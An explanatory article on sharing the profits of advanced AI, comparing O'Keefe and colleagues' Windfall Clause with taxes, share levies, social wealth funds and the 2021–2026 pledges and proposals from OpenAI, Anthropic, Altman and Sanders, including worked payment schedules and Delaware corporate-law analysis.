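# Sharing the profits of advanced AI: the Windfall Clause and voluntary pledges compared with taxes, wealth funds and public ownership

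## Who should receive the profits of advanced AI, and who should control the companies

Advanced AI could make a few companies richer than any company in history. There are three main ways to share that money more widely: companies can promise to give part of it away, governments can tax it, or the public can own part of the companies and collect profits as a shareholder. AI safety researchers have done most of the work on promises. Most arguments for taxes and public ownership have come from the left, although by 2026 people in the White House and the head of OpenAI also supported public stakes in AI companies.

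People debate who should control AI companies as well as who should receive their profits. A plan that spreads the profits widely can still leave the same people deciding what the companies build, how fast they build it and who may use it.

### Why a few companies might collect the gains

After a company pays its employees, suppliers and lenders, the remaining income, or surplus, belongs to its owners. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons to expect AI to enlarge this surplus and leave it in few hands.

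When software takes over work that employees used to do, the company pays less in wages and its owners keep more. Whether this happens across a whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution between human and automated labour, which measures how readily employers swap one for the other as their prices change. If it is below 1, people and machines mainly complement each other, so cheap automation makes human work more valuable and wages rise. Employers replace people when it is above 1, and the wage share of income falls. Because a small part of the population owns most shares and other capital, a shift from wages to profits widens inequality even if no single company grows very large.

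Two forces together could leave one AI company, or a handful, serving the whole world. A large AI model is expensive to create but cheap to offer to one more customer, which favours whichever company already has the most customers. AI systems can also apply what they learn in one field to neighbouring ones, which gives a company reason to gather many kinds of data and enter many lines of business.

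The profits of advanced AI might not concentrate in a few companies, and O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that economists are far from agreement on this. If an AI system's skills transfer badly between fields, each industry could have its own monopoly. More efficient use of data, or strict privacy law, would reduce the advantage of the largest firms. Competition could also pass much of the gain to customers as lower prices, leaving little surplus for any scheme to divide.

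Revenue from advanced AI is growing very fast, and investors expect it to grow much further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then $11.5 billion in a single quarter (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). By the end of July 2026 its revenue was reportedly running at more than $65 billion a year, up from about $9 billion seven months earlier (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*). On 19 November the company went public and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). It was valued at $1.3 trillion at the end of that day (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was valued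 at $852 billion when it filed confidentially in June to go public (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*).

None of this amounts to a windfall as O'Keefe and colleagues used the word. Their indicative threshold was annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. With gross world product at roughly $120 trillion, the threshold is about $1.2 trillion. Anthropic's annualized revenue in July was about a twentieth of that, before costs. Other companies were losing money. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cited internal OpenAI documents projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

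Investors are paying now for profits they expect later, and the proposals mostly concern those same profits. O'Keefe and colleagues saw an advantage in this, because people bargain more calmly over a fortune before they know who will have it than after some have grown rich and others resentful.

### How ownership of a company works

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally entitles its holder to a proportional part of any dividends, which are payments the company makes to its owners, and to a vote, mainly in electing the board of directors. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. A company can put its profits back into the business instead of paying dividends, in which case shareholders gain only if the share price rises and they sell.

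A company can also separate the right to profits from the right to control. It can issue non-voting shares that earn dividends, and special founder's shares that carry many votes but no dividends. Such arrangements are common in technology. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

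Dilution is the reduction in existing owners' percentage stakes when a company issues new shares to others. Someone with 10 of a company's 100 shares owns a tenth of it. If the company issues another 100 shares to somebody else, the first owner still has 10 shares but now owns only a twentieth of the company.

A social wealth fund is a publicly owned fund that holds shares and other assets for a whole population. When a state runs it, it is usually called a sovereign wealth fund. Norway built one from its oil revenues, and Alaska's pays residents a yearly dividend. Public pension funds are similar but invest only for their own members. Hornstein pointed out in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of them stand to profit from Anthropic's listing well before any national AI fund exists.

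A public fund can receive shares as a gift, buy them, or collect them through a share levy, a tax that a company pays in its own stock instead of cash. If the government buys newly issued shares, public money flows into the company, and Lichtenberg warned that a public stake in firms losing billions of dollars a year could amount to a bailout. A levy costs the public nothing up front, because existing shareholders bear the cost when their stakes are diluted.

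### Three rights that can move separately

Every scheme for sharing AI profits transfers at least one of three rights: to receive the money, to decide how it is spent, and to direct the company by choosing its board.

Tarn, an invented AI company, has 100 shares with one vote each. The founder holds 60 and outside investors hold 40. Tarn makes $100 million in profit a year and pays it all to shareholders, so the founder receives $60 million. The founder also picks the board, with 60% of the votes. If the public wanted a share of the profits, or some power over Tarn, it could use one of five methods.

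| What Tarn does | Who receives the public's money | Who decides how to spend it | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises half its profits to a charity | The charity: $50 million a year | Trustees whom Tarn appoints | The founder |
| Pays a 50% tax on profits in cash | The treasury: $50 million a year | The legislature | The founder |
| Issues 100 new non-voting shares to a social wealth fund | The fund: $50 million a year | Whoever the law puts in charge of the fund | The founder |
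| Issues 100 new voting shares to the same fund | The fund: $50 million a year | Whoever the law puts in charge of the fund | Nobody alone: the fund has 50% of the votes, the founder 30%, the investors 20% |
| Gives a public body one special share with 51% of the votes and no dividends | Nobody: existing owners keep the full $100 million | Does not arise | The public body |

The first four schemes take the same $50 million from the same people. The charity and treasury schemes differ only in who spends the money. The two share issues differ only in whether the fund's shares carry votes. If they do, the founder can no longer win a contested election against the fund; even with every outside investor's support, the founder can only tie. The special share in the last row gives the public power over Tarn but none of its profits.

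The right to a company's profits and the right to control it can still affect each other when different parties hold them. Suppose the wealth fund holds non-voting shares and the founder decides that Tarn should stop paying dividends and spend everything on new data centres. The fund still owns its shares, but its income from them falls to zero and it can't vote against the decision. A public body with a majority of the votes but no right to dividends would be tempted to order safety measures or price cuts because it would bear none of the cost, and investors will consider that before they put money into Tarn.

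Anthropic has already separated these rights. Its stock comes in five classes, three of which carry no economic rights, according to Lichtenberg's description of the company's filing. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never hold more than 49.9% of the vote. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1% on almost all shareholder decisions. It earns nothing, new stock cannot dilute it, and it belongs to a company owned by seven co-founders. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that four of them can direct the vote, because that company decides by majority. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which earn their owners as much as Class A shares do but carry a vote only when the law demands one.

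Another share, Class T, belongs to trustees who elect a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements are meant to insulate those trustees from any financial interest in the company. The founders' share helps elect only the remaining directors.

The founders could give away most of their claim on the company's profits without changing who controls it. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. If they all do, their combined stake will fall to about 2%, but the Class F share will still carry 50.1% of the vote.

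### Two traditions

The idea that AI companies should promise to share extreme profits comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that anyone who builds machines far more intelligent than people should do so for the benefit of all humanity, and suggested that a company could begin by promising that profits above some very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, would go to everyone. Colleagues at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford liked the idea but did not pursue it, because they were unsure whether directors could legally make such a promise given their duties to the company and its shareholders. Cullen O'Keefe studied the question as an intern there in the summer of 2018 and concluded that they could, as O'Keefe recounted in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen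 O'Keefe* (2020). That research led to the 2020 report on the Windfall Clause. Because private companies lead AI development, supporters of this approach look for a commitment that managers could make now, without waiting for a legislature. They also want to share the profits across national borders, since taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. The report explicitly supports government action and does not offer the clause as a replacement for it.

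The case for collective ownership is much older. Nineteenth-century socialists argued that owning capital gives people both an income from the work of others and power over those workers, and that common ownership would end both. Later social democrats were more willing to separate the right to profits from the right to control. The British economist James Meade complained that Britain's post-war nationalisations had given the state the management of whole industries but little net income from them, because the government had gone into debt to compensate the old owners. He preferred that the state hold shares, pay every citizen a dividend and stay out of management. Rudolf Meidner, an economist for the Swedish trade unions, proposed in the 1970s that large companies issue new shares each year to union-controlled funds, which would gain voting rights as well as a share of the profits. AI adds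 a new argument for collective ownership. If machines come to do most of the work, wages and strikes will become less effective ways of sharing income, leaving ownership as the main one.

Opinion on public ownership of AI companies no longer divides neatly into left and right. President Donald Trump spoke in favour of public stakes three days after Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to create them, while David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked nationalisation as a step towards fusing corporate and government power.

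### Main proposals, 2020 to late 2026

- 2020: O’Keefe and colleagues publish the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by AI companies to donate part of any windfall.
- March 2021: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposes in *Moore's Law for Everything* a yearly tax on large companies, payable in shares, to fund payments to all adult citizens.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes a restructuring that gives its nonprofit foundation about a quarter of the company.
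- April 2026: Altman outlines a US public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in growth from AI, as Lichtenberg reported.
- 2 June 2026: Sanders announces the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a one-time 50% share levy on the largest AI companies.
- 5 June 2026: Trump says that the US government may take direct stakes in AI companies.
- 18 October 2026: in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company commits 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that it wholly owns.

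## A binding promise made in advance: the Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The company, called the signatory, makes this promise to a distributor, which will receive the money and either spend it for the public good or pass it on. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a university or even a country could also sign, but they wrote mainly about private companies, whose directors have legal duties to shareholders.

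In most years a signatory would owe little or nothing. Large payments begin only when its annual profits before income tax pass 1% of gross world product (GWP), or about $1.2 trillion today. In a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues described a windfall as profits that no company could earn without fundamental breakthroughs in AI. They considered such profits unlikely but wanted a plan for them.

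### Why a company would sign before it expects to pay

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the contract in force before any AI company had a serious prospect of a windfall. A company with a small chance of earning trillions of dollars gives up little by promising away part of them, but once those earnings look likely, the promise becomes expensive and its managers have good reason to refuse. Signing could also bring goodwill from customers and employees immediately, while the payments might fall due decades later or never.

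Their case for the public benefit requires only a real chance that AI will put large numbers of people out of work for good, not a forecast that it will. Those people would have done nothing wrong, and retraining might not help, because their new skills could be obsolete by the time they had learned them. Windfall payments would insure them against becoming unemployable. Many poor countries also hope to grow richer by selling goods made with cheap labour, and automation could take away that advantage while the profits went to companies abroad.

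O'Keefe and colleagues also expected the payments to make politics more stable, because people whose living standards hold up are less likely to support a drastic or violent response to new technology. Concentrated wealth tends to bring cultural and political influence, and a lasting AI monopoly could give a few shareholders that influence for a very long time. Donating some of the wealth would reduce their influence, although the Clause leaves control of the AI itself in private hands.

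The most immediate gain for companies might be in hiring. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and protests at Google and Microsoft suggested that many of them care what their employer does. O'Keefe and colleagues cited a study which found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. The study covered ordinary corporate conduct, though, and engineers may not accept lower pay for a promise that might never cost their employer anything.

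Signing could also protect a company from governments. A state might hesitate to seize or heavily tax a business that had already agreed to share its profits, and a country that nationalised such a company would anger every other country expecting payments. The report gives the example of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company that made huge profits in the Belgian Congo from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. Worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government in 1946 a sum worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money, to spend on social welfare. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

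O'Keefe and colleagues gave two reasons why the Clause could be worth so much to the public yet cost companies so little. First, some of the benefits, such as easing people's fears about AI and putting pressure on other companies to behave well, would come even if no company ever earned a windfall. Second, shareholders discount a distant cost heavily, as they do any future debt, whereas the harm from a permanent concentration of power is just as bad if it begins in forty years.

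O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the promise to set serious companies apart from those engaged in "ethics washing", and they called signing a convincing signal because it is costly. But they also told companies that the expected cost was low, which makes the signal less convincing because almost any company could afford to sign.

### How much a signatory would owe

The windfall function sets the payment at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offered an example that works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket.

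| Annual profits as a share of GWP | In dollars, with GWP at $120 trillion | Rate on profits in this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

In their sample calculation, a company with profits equal to 2% of GWP pays nothing on the first 0.1% of GWP, 1% on the next 0.9%, and 20% on the remaining 1%. The last two bands come to 0.009% and 0.2% of GWP, for a total of 0.209%, or about a tenth of the company's profits. In today's dollars, the company earns $2.4 trillion and donates $250.8 billion, including $240 billion from the profits above $1.2 trillion.

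For any company with profits between 1% and 10% of GWP, the calculation reduces to a short formula. If profits are *p* percent of GWP, then

payment (as a percentage of GWP) = 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1).

At *p* = 1, a company gives away only 0.9% of its profits, or $10.8 billion out of $1.2 trillion. The share rises to 16.2% at *p* = 5 and 18.1% at *p* = 10, then climbs slowly towards 50%. A company could therefore earn more than any in history and still donate very little of its profit, unless its profits went well past the threshold.

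When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their paper, the Saudi state oil company Aramco was the only company with profits above 0.1% of GWP. Apple, the most profitable technology company, had earned about 0.06% of GWP in 2018. Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026, let alone its profit, was still too small to trigger any payment. The 1% rate roughly matches what a typical Fortune 500 company gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the US corporate tax rate. A company with a windfall would in effect pay a second layer of tax.

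### What the schedule has to achieve

O'Keefe and colleagues began with six requirements for any windfall function and used the brackets to show that a single schedule could roughly meet them all. They did not recommend these exact rates.

The first is transparency. Anyone should be able to work out what a company owes from its accounts and a published estimate of GWP, such as the World Bank's. Clear terms leave less to dispute, and courts enforce them more readily.

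The payment should also reflect the size of the world economy, a requirement the proposal calls scale-sensitivity. Advanced AI might make the economy grow so fast that a trillion dollars no longer counts as extraordinary. In one example from the proposal, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when forecasters expect a gross world product (GWP) of $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion. If GWP were only $120 trillion, the same profits would be a much larger share of the economy and the company would owe about $771 billion. Either amount would probably satisfy the adequacy requirement, that the money be in proportion to the problems it is meant to address.

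Small payments should start well before a windfall. The 1% bracket is meant to give a company practice in paying and the distributor time to build an organisation while little is at stake. The early payments also have legal value, because a company that has donated under the contract for years will find it hard to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

Incentive alignment means that a signatory should always gain by earning more. Brackets achieve this because each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, so a company entering a 20% bracket owes twenty cents on the next dollar. If the contract instead charged 20% of all profits once they passed $1.2 trillion, a company just below that line could lose $240 billion by earning one more dollar, and its managers would waste money to stay under it.

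The hardest requirement to meet is that signatories stay competitive with rivals that refuse to sign. Companies owe large payments only after succeeding on a vast scale, which helps. But investors in AI companies today are paying partly for the chance of that success, and a signatory offers them a smaller share of the profits. The most public-spirited companies could therefore run short of money and lose to their rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues said the project might not be worth pursuing if these perverse incentives proved unavoidable.

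### Payment in shares, and other versions

A signatory could pay in shares instead of cash. Tarn, the invented company with 100 shares, might agree to issue 25 new shares to a charity if its profits passed the threshold. The charity would then own a fifth of Tarn and collect a fifth of every later dividend, at the expense of the existing owners. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted such shares to carry no votes, to avoid the legal problems of transferring a large voting stake.

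Contingent convertible bonds could produce the same result. These are loans to a company that the lender can exchange for shares, but only after a certain event. The distributor would hold the bonds from the start and could exchange them for shares once the company had earned a windfall.

The contract could measure a company's market value instead of its profits. Managers can shrink reported profits fairly easily, but they can't hold down the share price without upsetting shareholders. However, a company might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit. The choice of measure would make a large difference now, since Anthropic would have passed a threshold of $1 trillion in market value on its first day of trading.

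Another version would limit what each shareholder can earn. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at one hundred times what they had put in. Under a Windfall Clause, any dividends above the limit would go to the distributor. This directly addresses the worry that a few lucky shareholders will take everything, but it leaves shareholders who reach the limit with shares that can never pay them another dividend.

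O'Keefe and colleagues also considered smaller obligations for companies with a better chance of a windfall, since the same promise has a higher expected cost for them. This might persuade the leading companies to sign, but it would set the lowest obligations for the companies most likely to owe anything.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that a signatory could attract investors by selling new preferred shares, whose owners would have a claim on the windfall ahead of the distributor's. In the comments on *FHI Report*, the post that announced the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2020, a former equity analyst argued that paying in stock instead of cash changes little, because a company can sell shares to raise cash or use cash to buy shares back. Exempting new investors from the promise would protect them, but it would also let the company escape its obligation. Three founders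 could sign the Clause early on, then sell exempt shares in successive funding rounds and pay their staff in exempt shares too, until the promise covered about 1% of the company.

O'Keefe replied that later feedback favoured a different method. The company would issue a special class of shares on the day it signed and place them in a trust. The shares would rank behind every other claim on the company, so they would be worth very little at first. This would settle the distributor's claim early, so later investors would know about it when they bought. But the more they expected the trust to collect, the less they would pay for the company's stock.

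The commenter Larks raised a broader objection based on the Chamley–Judd result, a well-known argument in economics that taxing the returns on investment eventually makes everyone poorer because people invest less. Larks gave the example of a project that returns 20% before tax. After a corporate tax of about 25% and a Clause payment of 50%, the return would be 5%, too low for most companies to invest. However, the 50% rate applies only to profits above a tenth of the world economy, and at the 20% rate the same project would return 11%. O'Keefe accepted that the Clause would discourage some innovation and that the report had not dealt adequately with this literature, but thought the other benefits probably outweighed the loss.

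### Why directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues tried to settle the legal doubt that had stopped Bostrom's colleagues. They looked mainly to the law of Delaware, where more large American corporations are incorporated than in any other state.

Delaware allows corporations to donate to charity, but directors must use that power in the company's interest. Under the business judgment rule, judges defer heavily to directors' decisions and do not require a benefit to be certain or even financial. The rule exists partly because decisions look worse in hindsight. If courts punished directors for every decision that turned out badly, directors would stop taking worthwhile risks.

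Delaware courts also require donations to be reasonable in size. Their guide is federal tax law, which lets a corporation deduct charitable gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, shareholders disputed a company's donations to a museum, which one side valued at 7% of net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved a settlement that included the donations without deciding who was right. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporation's gift.

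Under the illustrative brackets, a windfall payment would exceed 10% once a company's profits passed about 1.9% of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge the directors' decision at signing, not the payment in the year it falls due. The cost at signing was the possible payment multiplied by the small chance of ever owing it, then discounted because it lay far in the future. Directors could reasonably believe that goodwill, easier hiring and political safety were worth that much.

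Companies already make promises of this kind when they pay executives in stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy shares at six cents each. Earlier that year the whole company had been worth about $100 million. Zuckerberg used the options in 2012 and 2013 to buy 120 million shares and made more than $5.3 billion before tax. Nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth, and granting them was a normal business decision, even though a salary of that size would have been absurd for running a small company.

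The comparison supports the point about timing better than it supports the donation itself. Facebook received an executive's work in return for the options, while directors who sign a Windfall Clause must rely on less tangible gains. The argument also weakens as a company's prospects improve. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that signing might breach directors' duties if a windfall were imminent, and that courts might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract. Some AI companies may have more freedom. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

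Shareholders who wanted to challenge the promise would have to sue soon after the company signed it. Delaware courts normally apply a three-year limit to claims that directors broke their duties, counted from the date of the decision. In *Kahn v. Seaboard Corp.*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986, arguing that each payment was a new wrong. The court held that any wrong had occurred when the company signed, and that the later payments were debts under the contract. If a company signed a Windfall Clause in 2027 and became enormously profitable in 2040, its shareholders would by then be about ten years too late to sue.

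Even a timely lawsuit might not stop the payments. When shareholders of the energy company El Paso challenged its sale to Kinder Morgan, the court thought they would probably win on the merits. It still refused to block the sale on the terms they wanted, because that would have forced Kinder Morgan into a deal it never made. A distributor that had signed in good faith could ask for the same protection.

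O'Keefe and colleagues also looked briefly at China. Its company law requires businesses to bear social responsibilities, and its government encourages corporate giving, which they considered a promising start. None of them was an expert in Chinese law, and they called the analysis preliminary.

### Why the promise would bind

American courts usually enforce a promise only if each side gives the other something, which lawyers call consideration. The Clause would be an ordinary contract if a distributor provided consideration, which it could easily do, for example by agreeing to set up charitable programmes and publicise the company's role in them.

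The Windfall Clause could bind the company even if the distributor gave nothing in return. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, makes an exception for promises to donate to charity. In one of its examples, a donor pledges $100,000 to a university's fund-raising campaign in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two. The university continued its campaign in reliance on the pledge, so the donor's estate must pay the rest.

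California and New York are stricter and require that somebody act on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that creating a distributor would meet this requirement, as would persuading other companies to sign because the first one had. A distributor would therefore have a valid claim, but collecting from one of the most powerful companies in the world would be a separate problem. O'Keefe and colleagues also expected some signatories to look for loopholes.

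### A promise or a tax

O'Keefe and colleagues said that taxes often have more democratic legitimacy than a promise and that companies might comply with them more reliably, given the powers of the state. They preferred a promise only in some circumstances, mainly because they thought it would be easier to get.

A Windfall Clause needs the agreement of a few companies, while a tax needs a majority in a legislature, and sharing its proceeds with the world would need much more. Companies also earn praise for donating voluntarily, but not for obeying tax law. In the forum discussion, O'Keefe was fairly confident that companies were a better target than legislators because there were fewer people to persuade and a company's policy could be more flexible and easier to make permanent.

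This judgement looks less certain in late 2026. Sanders's bill and Trump's support for public stakes have not led to a law, but no AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause either.

Another advantage of the promise is that the company makes it before earning a windfall. Afterward, the company could spend enormous sums lobbying against a new tax. A legislature could also act early by passing a tax now that applied only to extreme profits. But a later legislature could repeal the tax under pressure from the company, whereas a company cannot cancel a contract on its own. O'Keefe and colleagues admitted that a rich signatory might instead use its resources to undermine enforcement of the contract.

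The strongest reason to prefer a promise is that a distributor could spend the money in any country. The most profitable AI companies will probably be in countries that are already rich, and national taxes would keep most of the money there. Governments could send it abroad, where it would often do more good, but they rarely choose to. If governments turned out to be better at spending the money, the distributor could pass it to them. But O'Keefe and colleagues warned that political realities might get in the way of a global scheme.

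They also wanted to avoid charging a company twice. They thought a well-designed global tax with broad legitimacy should replace the Clause, but that a badly designed national tax should not if the Clause was working well across the world. Since nobody could write a precise test for this in advance, they suggested letting a signatory ask an independent international body to decide.

The promise might discourage governments from taxing AI profits. O'Keefe and colleagues told companies that signing would make heavy taxation less likely, but also said that the Clause would not stop a state from taxing. Larks thought these claims conflicted. O'Keefe replied that they were compatible, since a private contract can't take away a government's power to tax but may make it less willing to use that power.

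That reply is logically sound, but it means the Clause could leave the public with less money. A signatory with $1.2 trillion in profits would owe $10.8 billion under the illustrative brackets, while an additional 1% tax on all its profits would raise $12 billion. If the promise persuaded a legislature to drop even that small a tax, the public would end up with less, although people outside the taxing country might still gain.

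O'Keefe and colleagues supported public solutions and wanted their report to start a wider discussion. They said of the Windfall Clause that they were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted".

### What has happened since 2020

After publishing the report, its authors planned to promote discussion of the idea with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits. OpenAI had helped to fund the research, and O'Keefe's contact address in the report was an OpenAI one, but the company does not appear to have signed the Clause. Five years later, Valenti wrote in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the Clause had "mostly sat on the shelf". Valenti proposed combining it with a small fee on electricity used by large AI data centres, so that a fund could start growing before any company earned a windfall.

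Some readers of the forum post wondered why companies would not sign at once. One suggested that companies could adopt the Clause together as insurance, so that whichever company won the race would compensate the shareholders of those that lost. O'Keefe said others had shown interest in such an arrangement, but that it might break antitrust law.

The fund that Anthropic announced in October 2026 resembles the version of the Clause based on shares and market value. Beyond the initial 5% of its stock, the company may add another 2% for every 50% rise in its value above a set baseline. But Anthropic's board can decline to make those additions, and Anthropic owns the fund. Under a Windfall Clause, the obligation would be fixed, and an outside distributor could sue to enforce it.

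Others have worked on the body that would distribute the money. One of the sketches in the 2020 report was a "Windfall Trust" that would hold the money for everyone alive, and the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes an effort to create one. By late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. In a recorded talk, *Windfall Trust*, Yelizarova said payments would go to the poorest people first and gradually raise a minimum income for all. In another recording, Yelizarova listed legal forms that might suit the trust, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, the perpetual charitable trust of Islamic law.

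The organisation has since turned much of its attention to governments. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policies for handling economic disruption from AI, along with plans to help individual countries prepare. IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a profile of the trust's founder and chief executive, describes the trust as a "policy accelerator" and lists the erosion of the tax base among its main concerns.

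## What AI companies and their founders have offered to share

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, but some companies and founders have made other offers. In 2021, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a yearly tax on large companies, and OpenAI has since talked to the US government about donating stock. Anthropic favours new taxes if AI destroys enough jobs, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth.

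These offers vary in how firmly they commit anyone. A proposed law binds nobody until a legislature passes it, and a reported conversation may lead to nothing.

| Who made the offer | What they would give | When | Who would receive it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | 2.5% of large companies' market value in shares, plus 2.5% of land value in cash | Every year, after a phase-in | All adult US citizens | Proposal for a law |
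| OpenAI, April 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Every citizen, through a Public Wealth Fund | Policy idea |
| OpenAI, mid-2026 | 5% of its shares, if other AI companies give the same | No date | A public fund or individual investment accounts | Reported conversation |
| Anthropic and its chief executive, June 2026 | Taxes at no stated rate | If AI causes severe and lasting job losses | People who need income support | Proposal for a law |
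| Anthropic, June 2026 | $200 million | No published schedule | Researchers who study economic policy | Company commitment |
| Anthropic's co-founders, January 2026 | 80% of their wealth | No date | Causes that the founders choose | Personal pledge |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | 5% of its shares, possibly more later | After stockholders approve | A fund that Anthropic owns | Conditional company commitment |

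None of these offers seems to give anyone outside the companies a right to sue for the money. Within its own structure, OpenAI also capped investors' returns, but it later dropped the cap. Its nonprofit foundation now holds about a quarter of the company.

### Altman's yearly levy

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and shift power from workers to the owners of capital. Income taxes would then do little to reduce inequality, because many jobs would no longer produce much economic value. Altman proposed taxing companies and land instead, where most of the wealth would be, and making every adult citizen a part-owner of the economy.

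A new American Equity Fund would collect two taxes. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and private landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment of cash and shares to use as they liked. Nobody could sell their future payments or borrow against them, because anyone who did would soon be as poor as before.

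Companies would find it easiest to pay by issuing new shares. If each year's new shares made up 2.5% of the enlarged total, the existing owners would keep 0.975ⁿ of their stake after *n* years, which is 78% after ten years and about half after 27. The Sanders bill would halve their stake all at once. Under Altman's plan, many of the shares would go to individual citizens, so no single public shareholder would need to build up a large block. Altman did not say whether the shares would carry votes.

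Altman preferred a levy on shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise their profits, delay them or move them abroad. Profits and share prices also often move separately, whereas everyone who owns a share wants its price to rise. Citizens would therefore have the same interest as investors in a company's success. A share levy also works when a company makes no profit, which would have mattered for OpenAI itself.

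Altman estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. He started with $50 trillion of US companies and $30 trillion of private land, assumed that both would double in value, and subtracted 15% for the effect of the taxes. A 2.5% levy on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or roughly $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. More than a third of the revenue would come from land. Altman also counted every US company on the stock market, although he meant to tax only the larger ones, so the payment would be somewhat lower on the same assumptions.

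Companies would have several ways to avoid the levy, and Altman suggested remedies for most of them:

- A company might move abroad, so the government could decide who owes the levy by looking at how much of a company's revenue comes from America.
- A company might stay private. Private companies with yearly revenue above $1 billion could build up a debt in shares until they went public, and those that waited too long could pay in cash.
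- A company might pay more money out to its shareholders instead of investing it. Altman considered this a larger problem than moving abroad and offered no specific remedy.

Altman also worried that citizens would keep voting themselves larger payments, and suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the rate of the levy. The rate would have to stay well below companies' average growth rate so that they could keep growing.

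The levy would start small and reach the full 2.5% only after the US economy had grown by half from the day the law passed. Growth of that size had taken 13 years up to 2019, but Altman expected AI to speed it up. The delay would make the law easier to pass. Like the Windfall Clause, the levy would require large payments only after the economy had changed. Cullen O'Keefe, who led the research on the Clause, and Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, were among those who reviewed drafts of the essay.

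Altman proposed, as a "conversation starter", that Congress tax every large company. He did not promise that OpenAI would hand over any shares if Congress declined.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI returned to the idea on 6 April 2026 in a policy paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) lists a public wealth fund among the paper's main suggestions, along with faster-acting safety net programmes and quicker construction of the electrical grid. The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in the growth that AI produces. It could make long-term investments in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens.

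The paper gives much less detail than Altman's essay about where the fund would get its assets. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work that out together, and named no percentage, contributors or date. Gardels noted this omission in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* and pointed to Altman's earlier 2.5% levy as one option.

A fund that invests across the whole economy needs either cash or shares in a wide range of companies. If AI companies donated only their own stock, the public would start with a stake in just a few firms, some of them losing money, and the fund would have to sell some of those shares to spread its risk.

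Gardels expected any proposal from a large technology company to serve its own interests, but he considered this one more comprehensive than anything politicians had produced. Wealth from AI will go mostly to shareholders, and the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of shares. A fund that gave everyone a stake would address that inequality directly.

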